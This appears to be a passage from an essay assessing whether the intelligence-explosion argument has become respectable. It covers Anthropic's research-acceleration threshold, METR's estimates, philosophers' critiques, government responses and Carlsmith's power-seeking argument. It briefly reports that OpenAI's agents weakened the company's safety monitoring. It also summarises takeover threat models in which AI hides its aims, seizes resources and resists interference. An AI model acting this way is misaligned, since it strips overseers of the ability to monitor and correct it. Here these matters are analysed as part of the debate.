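Anthropic's safety policy takes effect in stages as its models become more capable. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes one of the policy's thresholds, "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the speedup is plausibly due to AI rather than to computing power or other inputs.

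The company's estimates came steadily closer to this threshold during 2026:

| Date | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|
| April | Acceleration due to AI is "well short" of a sustained doubling |
| August, public report | AI makes research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August, private version | The best estimate is just below 2, but it is plausible that the true figure is higher |
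| Early November | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 does not trigger the threshold |

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the difference between the two August versions. METR had seen both, and calculated from the private one that a leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might plausibly have crossed the threshold already.

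Reasonable people could disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its assessment, thinks it has. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, also objects to the company's decision, days after METR published its estimate, not to trigger the threshold. The threshold's wording gives them some support, since it requires only that AI be a *plausible* cause. But METR's best estimate of 1.9 is slightly below 2 and covers only well-specified tasks, while the threshold is about capabilities overall.

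The policy also has a separate test for whether AI could replace the company's researchers. The system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's published report on the model's abilities and risks, described it as not close to substituting for them. Anthropic likewise judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 remained "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers". METR (2026) found that Mythos 5.2 had improved substantially on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. A company can therefore come close to doubling its speed while its AI still cannot do the whole job.

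### Two readings of the same evidence

Someone who expects an intelligence explosion and someone who doesn't can accept nearly all of these figures and still disagree about what comes next.

| Evidence | Reading of someone who expects an explosion | Reading of a sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| AI writes over 80% of Anthropic's code | AI has taken over one large part of research and is moving on to the rest | Coding was the easiest part to automate, and people now struggle to review all the code |
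| Anthropic's models improve about twice as fast as before | Better AI already leads to better AI sooner | New tools and more compute have given a one-off boost |
| People still choose the problems | AI is getting better at this too | This is what will limit progress |

Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Much depends on whether it compounds. If progress stays at twice its old speed, what would have taken ten years takes five. If the speed instead doubles every year, starting from twice the old speed, the same progress takes two and a half years, and the next ten years' worth takes less than a year.

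The AI researcher Nathan Lambert gives the sceptical view in *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay in Interconnects. Lambert expects AI to become central to AI research and progress to be rapid this year, so METR's later finding does not refute the essay. But Lambert thinks friction will use up more and more of the gains, and that progress will look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight.

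Part of the friction is that AI agents are good at lowering a model's error on a single test, but building a good model takes more than that. The best researchers make many ideas work together without damaging anything else. Lambert remembers similar excitement about "AutoML", software that automatically searched for better model designs, but it never changed researchers' jobs.

Lambert also thinks that adding agents should help less and less. A researcher may get a lot out of three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day, and copies of the same model tend to have similar ideas. Lambert expects arguments within companies over who gets the computing power, though this is a smaller obstacle. OpenAI's figures fit the point about supervision fairly well, since people still had to step in during most of the longer tasks. They are weaker evidence about large numbers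 of agents, because OpenAI was running only about one per person.

Anthropic answers this kind of objection by arguing that great ideas are rare in AI research and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that is right, AI could speed up research a great deal without good judgement about what to work on. But research would not necessarily keep getting faster, because once AI did all the routine work, the remaining human decisions would set the pace, as in the example with 40% coding.

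The next few years should make it easier to tell who is right. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If AI did nearly all the coding and experiments by then, but models were still improving only about twice as fast as before, it would be hard to argue that the acceleration compounds. If the rate fell back as soon as growth in research compute slowed, that would also count against Cotra's reading.

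Lambert's view would be hard to defend if, by then, models were improving at four times the old rate without faster growth in compute or staff, and as quickly on open-ended tasks as on checkable ones. Anthropic could also repeat its test of choosing what to try next. Human judgement would no longer be an obvious limit on the loop if the judge usually preferred the AI's suggestion, even where a good researcher had chosen well, and researchers who looked at the same cases agreed.

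## How respectable the argument is now

When Müller noticed a move towards respectability in 2011, nobody could measure how much AI was speeding up AI research. People now argue over such measurements, but that alone doesn't make Good's argument respectable. It could be called respectable because leading philosophy publications discuss it, because well-informed people think it is sound, or because institutions and governments act on it. An argument can meet one of these standards without meeting the others, since journals print many arguments that almost nobody believes and governments act on some ideas that philosophers ignore.

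### In journals and reference works

Müller wrote the 2020 version of *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the reference work philosophers use most. The encyclopedia has since published a revised text, written in early 2026, that treats the subject differently.

| | 2020 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Title of the section | "Singularity" | "Superintelligence & Existential Risk" |
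| What happens at a singularity | Machines that have reached the human level quickly improve themselves or build better machines, and people lose control | Machines surpass the human level, and people lose control |
| State of the discussion | Nobody has investigated the main assumptions in detail | The discussion "has moved to the mainstream" |
| Why discuss something improbable | Philosophers who think a singularity unlikely may be wrong | Philosophers who reject the arguments for existential risk may be wrong |

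In 2020 Müller complained that Kurzweil and Bostrom seemed to treat intelligence as a single dimension and that neither discussed it at any length. The 2026 section omits this complaint and cites recent work on whether today's AI is heading for a singularity and whether one is possible at all. The revised entry also reports that mainstream philosophy journals that used to ignore AI now publish papers on it.

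Müller wrote the original version of the entry, so it doesn't independently support his 2011 remark. The entry is also stronger evidence that superintelligence and its dangers have become mainstream than that Good's mechanism has. Both versions quote Good's famous passage, but the 2026 definition of a singularity leaves out machines that build better machines.

Better evidence about the mechanism itself comes from 2024, when *Philosophical Studies*, a leading general philosophy journal, published Thorstad's 25-page article against it, after two referees had commented on the manuscript. Editors rarely give that much space to refuting something they think no philosopher should take seriously. A rebuttal alone doesn't show that an argument is respectable, since philosophers have also published papers on why astrology is a pseudoscience. But Thorstad examines particular premises and growth rates,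 and calls their defenders "leading philosophers".

Another article from 2024, *Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk* by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, appeared in *Philosophy Compass*, which publishes surveys for philosophers who are not specialists. The article presents the singularity hypothesis as one of two influential arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe, and reviews objections to both.

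Philosophers have also begun to answer the critics. The abstract of a talk, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, describes the criticism from academic philosophers as "sustained" and accepts that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable. But according to the abstract, self-improvement could still change AI's abilities quickly enough to matter for safety.

The main defences took a less conventional path into philosophy than Thorstad's attack. Chalmers published in an interdisciplinary journal and Bostrom in a book. Kirk-Giannini posted *Rebooting the singularity* on an online forum for comments before seeking a journal. One commenter pointed out that the lower end of a range should have been 0.82, not 0.082, and questioned another figure. Kirk-Giannini agreed that both needed correcting.

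The same commenter doubted that a thousand copies of one AI researcher would be worth a thousand researchers, since the copies would share the same blind spots. Kirk-Giannini replied that a company that keeps hiring also gets less from each new person, because it runs out of the most talented ones, and that copies could retrain and develop new ideas. They were debating how much output extra researchers add, which is a number in a growth model. This is a real change from earlier philosophical arguments about the singularity, which were mainly about minds and machines.

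### Is it a religious belief?

Some critics think Good's argument does not deserve this attention. In his 2012 conference paper, Dreyfus wrote that "religion and technology converge" in the excited wait for the singularity. He thought hard-headed materialists were longing for eternal life and hoped to get it by turning themselves into information. He suggested that we face up to having mortal bodies, and perhaps even enjoy it.

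Kurzweil's work is the best support for this charge. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how he extends his law of accelerating returns back to the beginning of the universe. He calls the spread of order the purpose of technological change, and the singularity our "destiny". The historian Henry Adams had already drawn such a curve in 1909, when he predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

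Fisher and Severini distinguish people who think a transformation is inevitable from those who, like Bostrom, think it is only likely. Bostrom's version depends on two conditions, that technological trends continue and that superintelligence is feasible. Fisher and Severini suspect that his work also contains the idea that history moves towards a goal. Even if it does, Good's argument doesn't depend on that idea. None of Chalmers's premises mentions a purpose, and all of them leave open the possibility that war or a ban could prevent the outcome.

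Someone's motive for believing a claim is also not evidence that the claim is false. A patient may want a drug to work, but the trial's results don't depend on that. Motives matter when we have to rely on someone's judgement because we can't check the evidence ourselves. Kurzweil's hopes are a reason to be suspicious of the dates he predicts, but not of a measurement that other people can repeat.

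Hope also doesn't explain why many people believe in an explosion. Thorstad recalls that the young Yudkowsky called reaching the singularity as fast as possible "the Interim Meaning of Life". Yudkowsky still expects superintelligence, but now thinks it will be a disaster. Religions have apocalypses as well as heavens, so a critic could count fear as a religious motive too, but then the charge would apply to almost any prediction that matters.

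Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011), in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, argue for the charge that belief in the singularity is a matter of faith. They distinguish three kinds of people who might believe in something momentous that nobody can yet see. A rationalist requires a proof or a strong argument, an empiricist requires direct perception, and a fideist believes without evidence or even against it. They find neither a good argument nor any perception to support a singularity within about a century, so they conclude that people who believe in one are fideists.

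Nobody can perceive a future event, so this conclusion depends on how strong an argument has to be. If the argument has to be a proof, then believing that sea levels will rise over the next century is also fideism. If a probable argument is enough, the estimates in the growth models count as evidence, and critics have to show what is wrong with them. Vinge replied similarly when the full chapter appeared in 2012. He wrote that pure rationalism is not much use outside mathematics, and that people planning for the future have to consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each.

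The chapter also argues that Chalmers's first premise is uncertain, because human minds might be able to compute things that no ordinary computer can. Chalmers doesn't claim that the premise is certain, so this is a fair objection only to people who do.

Progress in AI has overturned one of the arguments against a singularity. In 2011 Bringsjord and Bringsjord cited as evidence against it the fact that "a sharp toddler of today makes a mockery" of any machine that tries to use language. Machines now hold long conversations and explain their reasoning in ordinary English. If failure at language was evidence against a singularity, success must be some evidence for it, though only for the step to human-level AI.

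*Why AI doomsayers are like sceptical theists and why it matters* (Danaher 2015) makes a more interesting comparison with religion. Sceptical theists hold that suffering which looks pointless is not evidence against God, because God may have reasons we can't understand. Bostrom similarly warns that a superintelligent machine which behaves well may be hiding its real aims until it is too powerful to stop. In a post for the IEET, a technology think tank, Danaher says he doesn't mean the comparison as an insult and has more sympathy for the pessimists than most critics do.

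If no good behaviour could ever count as evidence of safety, we could never learn that a machine was safe. Danaher thinks this might show that the pessimists' position is absurd, or might be another reason to accept it. He concludes that people in this debate need to settle how much weight to give a mere possibility. His point is about whether a superintelligent machine would be dangerous, so it doesn't affect the argument that one will arrive.

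### Floridi, Searle and Dennett

In a 2016 essay, *Should we be afraid of AI?*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi mocked both sides, calling one the "Church of Singularitarians" and the other, which denies that real AI is possible, the "Church of AItheists". Most of his scorn is for the Singularitarians. In *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*, Floridi (2022) attributes three dogmas to them: that ultraintelligent machines are likely or at least possible, that such machines might dominate us, and that our generation must prevent this or make sure that it goes well.

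Floridi compared the logical possibility of an intelligence explosion to Bertrand Russell's teapot. Nobody can disprove that a tiny teapot orbits the sun between the Earth and Mars, but that is no reason to believe it. Similarly, he argued, an explosion may involve no contradiction, but we should ignore it unless something in computer science makes it plausible. He thought nothing did, because existing machines had "the intelligence of an abacus, i.e., zero", and adding zeros only gives zero.

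The comparison to Russell's teapot was unfair to Chalmers and Bostrom even in 2022, since they had given reasons, good or bad, and had not merely pointed out that nobody could prove them wrong. It is harder to defend now because, while nobody can look for the teapot, METR has spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic measuring whether AI makes research faster. Floridi asked for evidence that an explosion was remotely plausible. Measurements like METR's are the right kind of evidence, though they don't show that an explosion will happen.

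Floridi's claim that machines have zero intelligence is also not enough to rule out Good's loop. He holds that machines can now act successfully without being intelligent, and he expects them to do more and more tasks, including some that are beyond us. If designing AI systems is one of those tasks, the loop could run whether or not we call the machines intelligent. Floridi would have to explain why machines that succeed at other tasks without intelligence could not also succeed at this one.

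Floridi also objects that the discussion is "irresponsibly distracting" when 2.2 billion people lack safely managed drinking water. Later advances in AI can't refute this objection because it is about priorities. It gives most people a reason to work on something else, but that reason weakens as the probability of an explosion rises, and it is not evidence that Good was wrong.

John Searle took a similar line in a 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a book by Floridi. According to The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he wanted to reassure readers that computers would not intentionally destroy us. Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, quotes his reason, that such machines have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". Although the two agreed about Bostrom, Floridi called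 Searle's review of Floridi's book "astonishingly shallow and misguided" in a letter to The New York Review of Books.

Searle may be right that computers don't literally want anything. Nothing AI has done since 2014 refutes him, because he would say that a machine only simulates thought, however well it behaves. For the same reason, we can't use his view to predict what machines will do. OpenAI's agents weakened the company's safety monitoring, and the effect was the same whether or not the agents had real motives.

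Dennett raised a different objection in *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?* (2015). He accepted that a singularity was possible in principle but compared it to an urban legend, a story that spreads because it is just plausible enough and has a thrilling ending. He thought the real danger was giving clueless machines authority far beyond their competence. Explaining why a story spreads or why people want to believe it doesn't show that it is false. Machines have become much less clueless since then, but people still trust them with tasks they do badly. Both dangers could be real, since a company that hands its research over to AI too early would be making the mistake Dennett described.

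### What researchers and philosophers think

Thorstad writes that a "nontrivial minority" of AI researchers endorse the singularity hypothesis. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Grace and colleagues, is the largest survey to cover a similar claim. In 2023 they questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, and asked some of them about the argument that, if AI did nearly all research and development, feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years.

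Just over half thought there was at least an "about even" chance that this argument was broadly correct, but fewer than a third called it likely or quite likely. Researchers are therefore divided, and few treat the idea as absurd. However, the question assumes that AI does nearly all the research, so someone who doubts this will ever happen could find the argument convincing and still not expect an explosion. The question is also about technology in general, not intelligence, and the researchers answered it before most of the evidence on how AI affects AI research was available.

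We know much less about what philosophers think. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, Chalmers and David Bourget asked philosophers 100 questions, and 1,785 took part. None of the questions was about an intelligence explosion, although Chalmers had written the best-known article on it. One was about uploading, and about twice as many respondents thought the person would die as thought the person would survive. Chalmers and Bourget evidently considered uploading, but not an intelligence explosion, a standard philosophical question by then.

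Without a survey, the best evidence is what philosophers have published, which overrepresents people with strong views. Thorstad rejects the hypothesis. Kirk-Giannini defends it, but thinks a weak version is easier to support. Ord thinks self-improving AI probably won't cause an explosion, but takes the possibility seriously enough to work out the mathematics. None of this suggests that most philosophers expect the fast takeoff Bostrom described, and those who work on the subject seem to be moving towards milder claims.

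It is also unclear whose opinion should count. Fisher and Severini argue that people disagree about AI's future mainly because they have different views of history and technological change, and that technical knowledge does not settle such questions. They cite the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who has attributed his worry about extinction partly to being "mildly depressed". They are right that someone can know how to train a model without knowing how technologies usually develop. But some of the most important questions, such as whether small experiments can replace large ones, are technical, and AI researchers are better placed than historians to answer them.

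### Institutions and governments

Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024. According to the institute's closing statement, the philosophy faculty had barred it from fundraising or hiring since 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. This is evidence that the institute had lost its place in the faculty, but only weak evidence about Good's argument, because the institute worked on many other subjects and the statement describes the trouble as administrative.

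Thorstad wrote the first version of his critique at another Oxford research centre, the Global Priorities Institute, so the university had not simply turned against the subject. Much of the work in favour of taking an explosion seriously now comes from Forethought, which is not part of a university. Ord, who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, published his analysis of growth with Forethought. Research outside universities can move faster, but philosophers who want the profession's attention still have to publish in refereed journals.

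The argument has had more success with donors and companies. Thorstad credits it with helping to shift money in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can, from global health towards preventing AI catastrophes. He also says it has influenced thinking about AI risk at institutions including Anthropic and research centres at Cambridge and Berkeley. Anthropic now has a formal threshold for how much AI speeds up its own research, so the company at least treats the feedback loop as something to watch for.

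Governments took up the subject through concern about extinction. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement by prominent AI researchers and executives that compared this risk to nuclear war. Fisher and Severini describe how UN Secretary-General António Guterres cited the warning less than two weeks later when proposing new international measures. He presented it as the view of experts in general, although experts were deeply divided.

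American legislators have since gone further. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced systems. Congress has not passed it. In November, according to the magazine Reason, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. This narrower ban would cover the process that Good described. Someone could support it without thinking an explosion likely, because even a small chance of losing control might justify it.

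The likelihood of an intelligence explosion still matters for less drastic policies. Thorstad gives the example of windfall clauses, which would commit AI companies to share their profits above some very high level. If an explosion is coming, a few companies could soon control most of the world economy, and almost nothing would be more urgent than these clauses. If growth will be slower, the clauses are still worth having, but governments have more time to introduce them.

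### Arguments for catastrophe without an explosion

The best-known argument that AI could destroy humanity, from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, relies on an intelligence explosion. If one machine improves much faster than all the others, it can become powerful enough to control the world before anyone reacts. Bostrom and Yudkowsky then argue that the machine could have almost any goal, and that most goals would give it a reason to seize resources and resist interference. Without an explosion, it is not clear how one machine would get so far ahead.

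The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith rebuilt the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) so that it doesn't depend on how fast machines improve. He divided it into six steps and estimated the probability of each by 2070, assuming all the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI systems that make plans, understand their situation and have advanced abilities | 65% |
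| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than systems that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of the systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
| This goes far enough to disempower nearly all of humanity permanently | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the estimates gives about 5%, which Carlsmith later raised to more than 10%. None of the steps requires machines to design better machines. Human researchers could develop the systems over decades, and many systems could together take power without any one being far ahead of the others.

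Thorstad's point that such arguments have more to prove applies here. Carlsmith replaces Bostrom's "cognitive superpowers" with ordinary means such as hacking, money, social influence and access to weapons, which are much less obviously enough. Thorstad points out that even someone who used every existing nuclear weapon to try to kill everyone would probably fall far short of causing an existential catastrophe. He thinks Carlsmith says too little to support the fifth step. If that step's probability were 4% instead of 40%, the total would fall from about 5% to about 0.5%.

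A slower rise gives rivals and governments time to react. Carlsmith can partly avoid this problem because his argument allows many systems to take power together, but he would still have to explain why people would fail to stop the systems after the warning of smaller disasters.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that safety research may not be urgent. If the danger is far off, research on today's systems may be useless for tomorrow's, just as safety methods for the expert systems of the 1980s would do little for neural networks. Later generations may also be richer and better informed. But a slow takeoff could still begin soon. If machines take twenty years to go from the human level to superintelligence and the process starts next year, people working on safety now will be dealing with its early stages.

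According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that people who dismiss the danger from AI rely on "survival stories" that are just as speculative as the stories of destruction. Someone who expects governments to respond in time, for example, is also making a prediction about unprecedented events.

The rebuilt arguments probably made philosophers less interested in the explosion as a reason to fear AI. A philosopher can now write about AI and catastrophe without defending any claim about self-improvement, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some of the discussion of long-term risk is moving away from superintelligence altogether. Over the same years, though, interest in the explosion as a forecast grew, because AI began to do much of the work of AI research. Kirk-Giannini has worked on both the risk and the forecast. He co-wrote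 a survey for *Philosophy Compass* that treats power-seeking and the singularity as separate arguments, and a year later he defended the singularity hypothesis with a new growth model.
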